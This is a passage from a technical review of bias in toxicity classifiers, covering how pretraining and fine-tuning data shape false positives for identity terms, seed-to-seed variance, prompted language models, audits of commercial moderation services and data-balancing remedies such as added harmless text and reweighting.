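
The toxic share is the proportion of a term's mentions in the fine-tuning data that occur in toxic comments. The controls include how common the term is and which template produced the sentiment figure. Across all pretrained versions of the model, β₁ was 0.376 and β₂ was 0.626, so a rise of 0.1 in negative sentiment was associated with about 3.7% more false positives, and a rise of ten percentage points in the toxic share with 6.3% more.

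These figures pool ordinary RoBERTa with versions that have noisy embeddings or reduced data. For ordinary RoBERTa alone, the coefficients are 0.591 and 0.650, so the same two steps correspond to 5.9% and 6.5%. But the steps differ in size relative to how much the terms vary. For sentiment, 0.1 is one standard deviation, while for the toxic share, one standard deviation is about 16 points among the 13 terms whose frequencies Dixon and colleagues published. A difference of one standard deviation thus goes with roughly 10% more false positives for toxic share, against 6% for sentiment. The fine-tuning data still has the stronger association with false positives, though by less than the pooled figures imply.

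Steed and colleagues also say that the fine-tuning data explains most of the correlation between intrinsic and extrinsic bias. On their account, the same prejudices appear in the pretraining and fine-tuning text, so a term treated negatively in one tends to be treated negatively in the other. If so, the coefficient on sentiment should shrink once the regression includes the toxic share. In the Wikipedia task, it barely changes, from 0.569 to 0.568. Adding the toxic share does raise the proportion of variation explained from 7% to 29%, but about 70% remains unexplained.

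Measurement noise probably accounts for some of the rest. The regression uses a separate sentiment figure from each template, and random variation between templates pulls β₁ towards zero. With one figure per term, the correlation between intrinsic and extrinsic bias is 0.59, so intrinsic bias alone would account for about a third of the variation (0.59² = 0.35). The false positive rates are noisy too. A test portion of 26,000 comments would contain only about eight with the word "bisexual", so one more false positive would raise that term's rate by an eighth or more.

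An alternative intrinsic measure, which compares the probability RoBERTa assigns to each identity term in toxic and non-toxic sentences, fits their account better. With this measure, adding the toxic share to the regression reduces the coefficient on intrinsic bias from 0.399 to 0.292, which is no longer statistically significant. So the toxic share clearly matters, but the regression does not establish that pretraining adds little.

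### A misprinted formula and an implausible accuracy

The text of the paper defines extrinsic bias by false positives, but the printed formula does not match. With T = 1 for a toxic comment, T̂ for the classifier's verdict and I = i for a mention of term i, the formula reads

Pr(T̂ = 0 | I = i, T = 1) / Pr(T̂ = 0 | T = 1).

Taken literally, this compares shares of toxic comments that the classifier misses, which are false negative rates. The ratio that the text describes would be

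Pr(T̂ = 1 | I = i, T = 0) / Pr(T̂ = 1 | T = 0).

A misprint is the most likely explanation. In their conference slides, Steed and colleagues describe the measure as high when a classifier wrongly censors an identity more often than the norm, and give "gay" as the example. The regression also supports this reading. If a classifier has mostly seen a term in toxic comments, it should flag more comments containing the term and miss fewer toxic ones. A positive coefficient on the toxic share therefore makes sense for false positives but would be odd for false negatives. Steed and colleagues released their results but not the code that trained the models and measured bias, so readers cannot check the calculation directly.

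The model without pretraining averaged 67.4% accuracy, which is harder to explain. About 10% of the Wikipedia comments are toxic, so labeling every comment "non-toxic" would be right about 90% of the time. An accuracy of 67.4% would be reasonable if the toxic and non-toxic comments had been balanced, but neither the paper nor its appendix mentions balancing them for this task.

Training may have failed in some of the ten runs. If seven runs reached 92% and three flagged every comment, the average would be 67.4%. This is only a guess, but a classifier that flags everything has a false positive rate of 100% for every term and therefore no disparity. Failed runs could thus produce the modest fall in median bias even if the absence of the stereotypes had no effect.

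Removing pretraining also removes the model's general ability to process English, along with the stereotypes, and 130,000 comments are very few for training a network with 125 million parameters from random weights. The resulting model's errors are therefore a poor guide to how a competent pretrained model without the stereotypes would behave.

### Why removing comments failed after pretraining

The most informative experiment combined two of the interventions. Steed and colleagues deleted comments that mention identity terms, then used the remaining comments to fine-tune both a pretrained model and one with random weights. The table shows how strongly each classifier's disparities correlate with those of ordinary RoBERTa.

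| Fine-tuning data | Pretrained | Not pretrained |
|---|---:|---:|
| All comments | 1 | 0.64 |
| Toxic comments with identity terms removed | 0.99 | −0.11 |
| All comments with identity terms removed | 0.93 | 0.09 |

A pretrained RoBERTa model fine-tuned on data without identity terms had almost the same pattern of disparities as before. It even classified the single word "gay" as toxic. Steed and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from the web that people often use the word as an insult.

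Fine-tuning can raise a classifier's toxicity score for "gay" even when the word is absent from the fine-tuning comments, because pretraining gives it an embedding close to those of some slurs. The slurs remain in the comments, and as the classifier learns to score them highly, the score for "gay" can rise too. In a model that starts from random weights, the embedding for "gay" has no meaningful neighbours, so if the word is absent from fine-tuning, nothing connects it to toxicity.

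Yet the disparity can arise without pretraining. When trained on all the comments, the model with random weights had much the same pattern as ordinary RoBERTa, and Steed and colleagues found that even a few mentions of a term were enough to produce it. Pretraining and fine-tuning can therefore each create the disparity alone. This would explain why interventions on the pretrained model achieved so little, since the comments could restore whatever the intervention removed, and why deleting comments achieved so little in a pretrained model.

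The result weakens the paper's case for concentrating on the fine-tuning data. If interventions on the pretrained model are "mostly futile", as the paper says, then deleting comments is too. The slides, by contrast, say that the pretrained model "does confer some prejudice" and recommend debiasing at both stages.

Deleting comments is also a crude way to change the data. Dixon and colleagues reduced disparities in a network that had not been pretrained by adding harmless comments that contained the identity terms. These additions can correct a classifier that rates "gay" as too toxic, while deletion leaves it with no examples to learn from. Steed and colleagues did not try adding comments in the toxicity task.

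Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of the study with BERT, 25 identity terms and five runs per intervention. They also found larger coefficients for the fine-tuning data than for intrinsic bias, and give the same formula for false positive bias. The paper is inconsistent on its central point. According to the abstract, even slight changes to the fine-tuning data have a significant effect after pretraining, but in the body, deleting comments with identity terms reduces bias only in models without pretraining.

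The biography experiment by Baksi and colleagues may be the source of the more optimistic sentence. Balancing the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation made no difference. They then used BERT's embeddings to find 75 words closely related to those pronouns and deleted them too, and the pretrained model's disparity fell for every occupation. This supports the explanation from neighbouring words, that a pretrained model can reconstruct a missing attribute from related vocabulary unless that vocabulary is also removed. The remedy would be hard to apply to toxicity classification, because the related vocabulary includes insults that the classifier has to recognise.

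### Debiasing in an earlier round of fine-tuning

In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) found that some reductions in disparity last through later fine-tuning, so the new data does not always restore the disparity. They first fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect hate speech, with a penalty for predictions that depended heavily on identity terms. They then replaced the last layer and fine-tuned the model again on other comments, without the penalty.

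The posts came from the social network Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. The table gives the false positive equality difference on 77,000 template sentences, where lower is better.

| Training | Gab, then more Gab | Stormfront, then Gab | Gab, then Stormfront |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Final round only | 21.5 | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Both rounds, no penalty | 17.7 | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Both rounds, penalty in the first | 10.0 | 12.2 | 6.9 |
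| Final round only, with penalty | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

An extra round of training reduced the disparity even without the penalty, so the fair way to test the penalty is to compare the two middle rows. When both rounds used Gab posts, the penalty lowered the disparity from 17.7 to 10.0, well beyond the variation between runs. It lowered the disparity by less than 2 points when the two rounds used different sources. In the Stormfront-to-Gab case, chance could explain the difference, because the standard deviation between runs was 3.3.

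Results on real sentences were similarly mixed. Jin and colleagues used 25,000 harmless New York Times sentences that contain identity terms, as earlier researchers had. A model fine-tuned only on Stormfront flagged 27% of them, while one fine-tuned first on Gab with the penalty and then on Stormfront flagged 19%. The disparity on Stormfront's own posts did not improve, but Jin and colleagues consider that result less reliable because it rests on far fewer examples.

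They also tested bias against a group of writers. Using two Twitter datasets, they trained the first-round model so that its internal vectors would not reveal whether a tweet was in African-American English. The final model flagged 19% of a large collection of tweets in the dialect, down from 21% without the first round. (They treated all of these tweets as harmless, which is roughly but not exactly true.)

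The penalty's effect appears to have lasted because the penalty changed how the model responds to training. After the first round, identity terms had less influence on the predictions, and small changes to the parameters altered that influence less than in an ordinary model. The next round was therefore less likely to restore it. Freezing everything below the last layer to preserve the improvement gave inconsistent results. It lowered the disparity in the Stormfront-to-Gab case but raised it in the reverse case, and it made the classifier less accurate in both.

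This worked better than SentDebias, possibly because Jin and colleagues changed the whole network while it was learning a closely related task. SentDebias only subtracts a few directions from the embeddings, and the rest of the network can rebuild them.

Agarwal, Veerubhotla and Bansal (2023), in *PEFTDebias*, show that debiasing the whole network before fine-tuning is not sufficient. They trained all of BERT's parameters on text in which they had swapped the words for racial groups. This moved its score on CrowS-Pairs, an intrinsic bias test where 50 is neutral, from 62.3 to 45.6. But after fine-tuning on Gab posts, the model's disparity in false positives was 1.07, slightly worse than ordinary BERT's 1.01. Agarwal et al. attribute such failures to "fairness forgetting", in which fine-tuning overwrites the debiasing.

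They solve this by storing the repair in a small set of additional parameters and freezing those during fine-tuning. The best version lowered the disparity on Gab to 0.54. On a different hate speech dataset, the same approach gave a disparity of between 0.31 and 0.34, compared with 0.34 for ordinary fine-tuning. As in the study by Jin and colleagues, the repair worked best on data from the same source.

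### Why intrinsic scores predict so little

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether an intrinsic score predicts disparities in the finished classifier. They made static embeddings more or less biased, measured the change with a word association test, froze the embeddings, and trained a classifier on top. They did this with hundreds of models and found no correlation that held across tasks and languages.

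Their English hate speech test used 10,000 tweets that they had labelled as targeting men, women or neither. Overall, the association scores and the classifier's disparities were unrelated. Within each method of changing the embeddings, the association scores had a moderate correlation with the disparity in true positive rate, positive for one method and negative for the other.

The choice of embedding could reverse the disparity, even though the association score could not predict it. With fastText embeddings, precision (the share of flagged tweets that really are hateful) was 10 points higher for tweets about men than for tweets about women, but with word2vec it was 4 points lower.

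A likely reason is that the score tested whether embeddings link women with family and men with careers, which has little to do with recognising abuse. The clearest positive correlations came from deciding whether "she" in a sentence refers to, for example, the nurse or the farmer, a task that also depends on occupations. Even on that task, they appeared with word2vec but not with fastText.

*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) found some support for this explanation in contextual models. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues fine-tuned 19 pretrained models on Jigsaw's comments and compared intrinsic fairness scores with the variation in false positive rates between groups. With a score based on pleasant and unpleasant words, the correlations were −0.12 for gender, −0.06 for race and 0.28 for religion. With words typical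 of toxic and non-toxic comments instead, they rose to 0.04, 0.08 and 0.42. With only 19 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be distinguishable from zero, so even the higher correlations are weak evidence.

These near-zero correlations are compatible with the 0.59 that Steed and colleagues report. Cao and colleagues compare models, testing whether a pretrained model with larger gaps between groups becomes a classifier with larger gaps, while Steed and colleagues compare terms within one model, testing whether those with the worst associations also have the most false positives. All 19 models could have their worst associations and their worst errors on "gay" even if the models with worse associations did not tend to make worse errors.

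Elsafoury and colleagues also suggest that uneven test data hides the relationship. After they balanced their test comments by swapping identity terms, CrowS-Pairs scores correlated positively with disparities in all three of their models. But scores on the sentence association test SEAT then correlated negatively, and each correlation is based on a handful of data points. The balancing may have helped, but this is too little evidence to overturn the results from 19 models.

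### Prompting without fine-tuning

Many developers now prompt a large language model instead of fine-tuning a small one. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, tested the transfer hypothesis in this setting with Llama, Falcon and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On the pronoun task, they measured how much more often a model chose each occupation when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she". They applied this measure to both the model's unprompted continuations and its answers to prompts.

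The correlation across occupations was at least 0.94 in every model. In a separate question-answering task, it was at least 0.69 for religion and 0.47 for sexual orientation. Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that bias transfers, but make no claim about cause. Neither task involves toxicity, so these figures cannot be used to predict how a prompted model would score comments about gay people or Muslims.

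High correlations are less surprising after prompting than after fine-tuning, because prompting leaves every weight unchanged and both measurements use the same sentences. They were not inevitable, though, since a prompt that asserted the opposite stereotypes made the correlation negative (−0.62) in the smaller Llama model. The correlation can also stay high when bias falls substantially. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, an ordinary prompt reduced the average bias from 22% to 10%, while the pattern across occupations stayed nearly the same.

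One study found that the biases of Mistral and Falcon before and after instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning that teaches a language model to follow requests, correlated at 0.98 or more. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports a similar result for cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of reasoning. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data.

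### Where the studies still conflict

Most of these findings are compatible if fine-tuning replaces an association only when its data contains strong evidence about that association. General instructions probably contain little evidence about which occupations go with which pronouns, so the pattern from pretraining survives. The Wikipedia comments contain hundreds of examples of "gay", most of them toxic, so fine-tuning on them can create a disparity regardless of the pretrained model's associations. Deleting those examples leaves the pretrained associations to determine the result.

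This does not settle how much a pretrained model contributes when the comments are unaltered. *From Global to Local* (2025), a study of the image and text model CLIP, argues that the pretrained model contributes very little, and offers a proof that different pretrained models converge on the same internal representation when developers adapt them to the same language model. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) found cases in Bengali that the fine-tuning data alone could not explain. Neither study covers English toxicity classifiers.

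It is also unclear why the repair by Jin and colleagues partly survived a second round of fine-tuning while the full repair by Agarwal and colleagues did not. Jin and colleagues used labelled hate speech in the first round, and Agarwal and colleagues used unlabelled text with swapped words. They also used different pretrained models, so the type of repair may not be the reason.

A cleaner test would be to pretrain two models on text that differs only in how it uses identity terms, then fine-tune both on identical comments. Both would have learned English, unlike a model with random weights, and any difference in their disparities would come from the altered text. None of these studies ran this test for toxicity classification.

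## How disparities differ between models, training runs and prompted language models

Classifiers fine-tuned on the same comments can differ in how they treat groups, either because they started from different pretrained models or because training is partly random. Baldini and colleagues measured both effects by fine-tuning 14 pretrained models on Civil Comments and on HateXplain, which contains about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab.

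### Similar accuracy, different gaps

The models range from ALBERT (12 million parameters) to DeBERTa-large (400 million). Baldini and colleagues compared comments that mention any religion with comments that mention none, and did the same for race and gender. They measured the gap between the two sets as the violation of equalized odds.

Every model was about 95% accurate on Civil Comments, but a classifier that never flagged anything would be about 92% accurate. The equalized-odds gap varied much more, by up to 0.10 between models on Civil Comments and 0.15 on HateXplain, so developers can learn almost nothing about a model's gap from its accuracy.

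In these tests, larger models tended to have slightly smaller gaps. The correlation between size and gap was −0.357 on Civil Comments and −0.188 on HateXplain, so size accounts for only about 13% and 4% of the variation. Earlier work had pointed in both directions. Larger models can absorb more of the prejudice in uncurated web text, but researchers had also found that shrinking an image classifier made it more biased.

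Both correlations are statistically significant by the usual test, but that test treats about 150 training runs as independent when they come from only 14 models. The models also differ in architecture and pretraining text, so even a reliable correlation would not show that size was the cause. For religion, a large model (ELECTRA-large) had the best combination of accuracy and gap on Civil Comments, while a small one (DistilBERT) had the best on HateXplain.

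The gap can vary more between groups within one model than between models. BERT's gap on Civil Comments was 0.20 for comments that mention Muslims, 0.10 for those that mention Christians and 0.06 for those that mention Jews. The combined gap for religion was 0.18, which is close to the gap for Muslims but much larger than the other two.

### The luck of a single run

A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a program. In fine-tuning, it determines the starting weights of the model's new last layer and the order of the training comments. Neither is meant to affect fairness, and developers normally pick the seed arbitrarily.

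Baldini and colleagues trained each model with eleven random seeds. For DeBERTa-large on HateXplain, balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80, while the gap for religion ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. Depending on the seed, the model was one of the best or one of the worst classifiers in the study.

Accuracy can stay the same while the gap changes because the gap depends on far fewer posts. HateXplain's test set has 1,924 posts, of which 468 mention religion. Suppose 120 of those are harmless. If a new seed changes the predicted label of 12 of them from "harmless" to "toxic", the false positive rate for religion rises by 10 percentage points, but only 0.6% of the predictions on the test set change. Civil Comments has 3,316 test comments that mention religion, and changing the seed there changed the gap by no more than about 0.05.

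A range of 0.19 over eleven runs implies a standard deviation of about 0.06, which makes results from a single run unreliable. Two runs of the same setup would differ by 0.08 or more about a third of the time. A researcher who trained DeBERTa-large once with a new debiasing method and once without it could easily see the gap fall from 0.25 to 0.17 even if the method had no effect. With five runs of each, the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages would be about 0.04, which is still large compared with many published improvements.

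DeBERTa-large is an extreme case, but several other models also varied by 0.15 or more between seeds on HateXplain. That is as much as the 14 models differed from one another, so the ranking of models on HateXplain may be mostly luck. On Civil Comments, the differences between models were about twice the largest difference between seeds, so some are probably real.

An average over seeds is the right figure for comparing methods, but a website uses one trained copy of a classifier, and people who write about their religion there are affected by that copy's gap rather than the average. The site therefore has to test the copy it will use, and test again after each retraining.

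### More comments after accuracy levels off

Baldini and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on progressively larger portions of each dataset, averaging over eleven seeds at each size and excluding the few runs in which training failed. On Civil Comments, accuracy soon levelled off, but the equalized-odds gap generally kept shrinking as they added comments. A developer who stopped collecting labels when accuracy levelled off would have missed further improvements in fairness.

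The makeup of the training data may explain this. Only about 3.5% of the 1.4 million comments mention a religion. A small portion of the data is enough for the classifier to learn what most toxic comments look like, and those comments largely determine overall accuracy. That portion contains far fewer harmless remarks about Muslims or Jews, so the classifier can keep learning from such remarks long after overall accuracy has levelled off.

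On HateXplain, accuracy was still rising at the full training set size, and the gap went up and down without a clear trend. With only 15,383 training posts, the classifiers may never have reached the stage at which extra data mainly helps the rarer groups. The effect on Civil Comments came from adding more data of the same kind, so it doesn't imply that a larger dataset with a worse link between identity terms and toxicity would help.

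### Asking a language model

*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (Kher, Do and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest comparison of language models prompted to detect toxicity, covering 56 models. The paper proposes a way to choose among several classifiers while they are in use, and the comparison is one of its test cases. The models' answers come from HELM, a Stanford benchmark published in 2023, so the models are now several generations old.

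Kher and colleagues prompted each model to answer "True" or "False" to whether each of 2,000 comments from Civil Comments was toxic. Half of the comments mention Black people and half mention white people. For each of the 56 results, they measured the gap as the difference between the two halves in the share of comments labeled toxic. This measure, statistical parity, does not account for whether the labels were correct.

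| Model | Accuracy | Gap in share called toxic |
|---|---:|---:|
| RedPajama Instruct 3B | 72.2% | 9.1 points |
| Llama 2 7B | 72.0% | 23.1 points |
| text-babbage-001 | 70.6% | 0.0 points |
| text-davinci-003 | 65.5% | 10.7 points |
| RedPajama Base 3B | 53.8% | 76.1 points |
| Llama 2 70B | 51.4% | 1.3 points |
| OPT 66B | 29.5% | 0.2 points |

Of the 2,000 comments, 29.4% are toxic, so a model that always answered "False" would be 70.6% accurate and have no gap. Four models have exactly these figures, almost certainly because they always answered "False". OPT 66B seems to have called nearly everything toxic. Only six of the 56 models were more accurate than always answering "False", the best by 1.6 points.

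Most of the small gaps in the table are therefore not evidence of fairness. The selection method has the same problem. It scores each model by its accuracy minus the weighted gap, and once the weight exceeds about 0.3, the models that apparently never call anything toxic score highest.

The largest gaps, such as one of 76 points, must come partly from errors, because the true shares would differ by only 59 points even if every toxic comment in the set mentioned the same group. But the table doesn't give error rates by group, so it can't show whether a model over-flagged comments about one group or missed abuse of the other.

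Human judgements show gaps of this kind too. Kher and colleagues also used data in which ten panels of crowdworkers labelled 1,471 tweets for hate speech. The two groups were tweets in African-American English and other tweets, so the comparison concerns how people write rather than whom they mention. The panels' gaps ranged from 1.2 to 12.6 points, and the most accurate panel, at 83%, had the largest gap.

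### Changing the group in the prompt

*When to Invoke* (Ren, Luo et al., 2026) ran a counterfactual test on two newer models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B. The test used sentences of implicit hate, which attacks a group without slurs or open threats, and put different groups into each one, as in "[group] should not be allowed to live here". Each model gave every version a probability of being hateful, and the paper calculated the variance of these probabilities across groups for each sentence.

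On tweets from American extremist groups, GPT-3.5-Turbo's variance averaged between 0.11 and 0.12, a standard deviation of about 0.34. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is enough to move many sentences across any reasonable threshold. Llama's variance ranged from 0.06 to 0.11. But some of this variation may be correct, because many hateful tweets rely on a stereotype about one group. The test also contains no harmless comments, so it can't show whether the models flag them too often.

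Ren and colleagues then tried to remove the variation with a second prompt, which instructed the models to give all versions of a sentence nearly equal probabilities, at most 0.02 apart, and to add offsets of −0.01, 0 and +0.01 in turn. The variance fell to about 0.00007. The offsets alone have a variance of 0.000067, so the result mainly shows that the models followed the instruction. The paper reports no accuracy figures, and a counterfactual test means little without them. In practice, the software would also have to write the alternative versions of each incoming comment before the model could compare them.

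Other developers use guard models, which are language models trained to screen what people ask a chatbot and what it replies. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) tested Meta's Llama Guard 3 on text that is biased against demographic groups, and concluded that current guard models are not good enough to detect such text. Larger general-purpose models also had trouble identifying the targeted group, especially when the text expressed a stereotype. These tests concern abuse that a model misses, so a guard model could fail them and still treat harmless comments about every group alike.

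### Five commercial services

Many websites buy toxicity scores from a company and never see the model. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial scoring services between March and August 2024. They used Civil Comments, HateXplain, ToxiGen and a collection of social media posts with implied stereotypes. ToxiGen consists largely of machine-written statements about minorities, many of them hateful without using slurs. The table gives false positive and false negative rates (FPR and FNR) on three of the four datasets.

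| Service | Civil Comments, FPR | Civil Comments, FNR | HateXplain, FPR | HateXplain, FNR | ToxiGen, FPR | ToxiGen, FNR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 44.2% | 20.0% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 76.8% | 4.0% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 61.2% | 10.3% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 41.1% | 8.9% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 42.3% | 20.6% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

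The balance of errors depends heavily on the text. Perspective flagged almost none of ToxiGen's harmless statements but missed three-quarters of the hateful ones, while on HateXplain it flagged 42% of the harmless posts. (OpenAI's figures for ToxiGen don't add up. With equal numbers of hateful and harmless statements, they imply an accuracy of 81%, but the paper reports 70%, which would require a false negative rate of about 54%.)

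Hartmann and colleagues compared groups on Civil Comments using pinned AUC. They kept equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments for every group, which avoids the metric's best-known fault.

| Comments about | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Asian people | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Black people | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
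| Disabled people | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Jewish people | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Latino people | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Muslims | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Women | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.94 |

Comments about LGBTQIA+ people and Black people have the two lowest values at every service except Google. This contradicts the paper's text, which describes Black people as the group with the second most accurate moderation. The figures for Latino people come from only 130 comments, so they are much less certain than those for Black people, which come from 4,230.

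Hartmann and colleagues conclude from the error rates on all the datasets that the services tend to over-flag text about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people, and to miss hatred of disabled, Asian and Latino people. They also found that the services often miss implicit hatred of LGBTQIA+ people.

Google's service had the most extreme result, with a false positive rate that reached 99% for ToxiGen statements about Jewish or disabled people. This may be partly because of how the audit combined scores. Each service returns scores for several categories, and Hartmann and colleagues took the highest score among those they considered relevant. Their appendix lists "Religion & belief" and "Health" among Google's categories. If they counted these as relevant, a harmless remark about Judaism or disability could be flagged simply for its subject. That would also explain why Google's scores changed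 little when "Christian" replaced "Muslim", a result the researchers found hard to reconcile with the error rates. However, they say the false positive rate stayed high in several configurations, so this explanation is uncertain.

### What the services react to

The audit also swapped identity terms in short template sentences, such as "Being gay is great" and "Being straight is great". In harmless sentences, terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the toxicity scores from all five services. "Gay" stood out, scoring 0.24 higher on average than its counterpart. OpenAI's service showed the least bias in this test, and Amazon's was the most sensitive to terms for Muslims and Jews.

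Terms for Latino people usually scored lower than "white". Hartmann and colleagues take this as a sign that the services were trained on too few examples of anti-Latino hatred. But "white" is a poor baseline because classifiers can over-flag it too, as Surana found with DistilBERT, so the gap may only mean that "white" scores too high. In the audit's illustration, "Being white is fun" averaged 0.33 across the services, compared with 0.18 for "Being male is fun".

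Two of the researchers then read about 2,000 of the errors, along with estimates of how much each word had contributed to the score. Neutral mentions of a group made up 27% of Microsoft's false positives, 20% of Amazon's, 18% of Google's and 15% of OpenAI's, but only 6% of Perspective's. Other false positives included harmless uses of slurs and replies that condemned hatred. The researchers also disagreed with some of the labels, judging 13% of Perspective's false positives to be hateful and between 7% and 12% of each service's false negatives not to be.

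### Whether newer classifiers are fairer

Perspective is the strongest evidence of progress. In 2017 it gave "I am a gay black woman" a very high toxicity score. By 2024 it rarely flagged harmless ToxiGen statements, and few of its false positives were plain mentions of a group. Its main weakness by then was missing hatred expressed in polite words. The disparity seems to have changed in kind as well as shrunk, since people often targeted by such language gain little from a classifier that merely no longer flags mentions of their group.

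The results for the other services are less encouraging. The difference of 0.24 between "gay" and "straight" is far smaller than the 0.96 that Garg and colleagues found in 2018, but their figure comes from one striking sentence and a network they trained themselves. In 2024, "gay" was still causing problems in commercial products. For prompted models, the evidence is too old and too indirect to say whether they are fairer than a fine-tuned BERT.

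These studies don't measure disparities on a common scale. Baldini and colleagues measured differences in error rates for broad groups, Kher and colleagues measured differences in the share called toxic, and Ren and colleagues measured the variance between versions of a sentence. Three of the four comparisons that use real comments draw on Civil Comments or HateXplain, but they select different comments from them. For its overall results on Civil Comments, the 2024 audit kept only comments on which all raters agreed, which removes the hardest cases. Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, also published Civil Comments, so Perspective may have had an advantage on it. Perspective's overall AUC was 0.97 on Civil Comments and 0.70 to 0.83 on the other three datasets.

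A commercial service can also change between two runs of the same test. Hartmann and colleagues report in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. Jigsaw had retrained the model without publishing a record of versions, so researchers may measure a disparity in a model that nobody can query a year later.

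## Reducing disparities by changing the training data

The Wikipedia classifier learned to treat "gay" as a sign of toxicity because most of the training comments containing the word were toxic. Developers can change this association by adding harmless comments that contain the word, giving the existing comments different weights, rewriting them or correcting their labels.

### Adding harmless text

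Dixon and colleagues added harmless text in four steps:

1. They compared how often each identity term on their list appeared in toxic comments and in comments overall, and picked out the terms with the greatest imbalance.
2. They sorted the comments containing each of these terms by length and calculated the toxic share at each length.
3. At each length, they added harmless text containing the term until its toxic share matched that of the whole dataset.
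4. They trained a new network on the enlarged dataset.

Lowering the toxic share of comments containing "gay" to 9.6% would require adding about 3,200 non-toxic comments. The training set has 640 comments containing the word, about 370 of them toxic, and it would need about 3,850 for those 370 to make up only 9.6%. If one ignores length, the additional comments would account for about 70% of the 4,620 texts that Dixon and colleagues added for all terms together.

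Length matters because the overall toxic share for a word can be correct while the share among short or long comments is not. Suppose that 80% of short comments containing "gay" are toxic but only 30% of long ones. Adding only long harmless texts that contain the word could bring the overall share down to 9.6%, but 80% of the short comments containing it would still be toxic.

The original problem was that harmless comments containing these terms were scarce, so Dixon and colleagues added sentences from Wikipedia articles. They assumed this text was harmless, and raters who checked 1,000 examples agreed in 99.5% of cases. The additions enlarged the training set by only 3.6%. As a control, the researchers also trained networks on the comments plus 4,620 randomly chosen article texts. They trained ten networks of each kind.

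| Training data | AUC, ordinary comments | AUC, templates | False positive equality difference | False negative equality difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Comments only | 0.960 | 0.952 | 74.13 | 36.73 |
| Plus random article text | 0.957 | 0.946 | 77.72 | 36.91 |
| Plus harmless text with identity terms | 0.959 | 0.960 | 52.94 | 30.73 |

The false positive equality difference fell by 29%, while in the control it rose by 5%, so the reduction came from the identity terms in the added text. The false negative equality difference also fell, by 16%, although the additions were aimed only at false positives. This is likely because a classifier that gives high toxicity scores to all comments about gay people misses unusually few attacks on them, and lowering those scores brings its miss rate closer to the rate for other groups.

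Only the relative changes are safe to use, because 74.13 is too large for one network and is probably the sum for all ten. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2020) reprints 74.13 and 52.94 as 7.413 and 5.294, which fits this explanation.

The improvement lowered AUC on ordinary comments by only 0.001, and even that may overstate how much worse the classifier became at judging them. The test comments come from the same sample as the training comments, so "gay" usually appears in toxic comments there too, and a classifier that stops relying on the word loses a cue that raises its score on this test.

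### Perspective's first and sixth versions

Jigsaw used the same method in Perspective, so researchers could check its effect on real comments. Borkan and colleagues compared Perspective's first toxicity model with its sixth, which Jigsaw had trained with added harmless text. On template sentences, the sixth model less often scored harmless sentences containing "gay", "lesbian" or "homosexual" above toxic sentences about other groups. But the average equality gaps for these words hardly changed, so harmless sentences containing them still tended to score higher than other harmless sentences.

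The sixth version did better for most groups and metrics on real comments under 100 characters, but the two versions differed little when Borkan and colleagues included comments of every length. Jigsaw had added text mostly at short lengths, where the imbalance was greatest, and longer comments had shown less bias to begin with. Conversation AI described the results on real data as "mixed".

The model did not improve on short comments about Black and Asian people, groups for which Jigsaw had added no harmless text. This suggests that the added text helped the groups that did improve. The two versions may differ in other ways, but a general improvement in the model should also have improved results for comments about Black and Asian people.

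The first step of the method, counting words, can miss a bias that needs correcting. In the Wikipedia data, "black" is only slightly more common in toxic comments than in comments overall, so by this count there is little to correct. Yet comments about Black people were among those that both versions of Perspective most often scored too high.

### Weighting the comments already there

Zhang, Bai and colleagues balance the data without adding any text. They multiply the classifier's error on each training comment by a weight,

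w = Pr(y) / Pr(y | z),

where y is the comment's label and z stands for the identity terms it contains and its length. Leaving length aside, take the 868 comments containing "gay" in the full Wikipedia set, of which 57.4% are toxic. A toxic one gets a weight of 0.096 / 0.574 = 0.17, and a harmless one gets 0.904 / 0.426 = 2.12. After weighting, toxic comments make up 9.6% of the total for "gay", the same as in the whole set.

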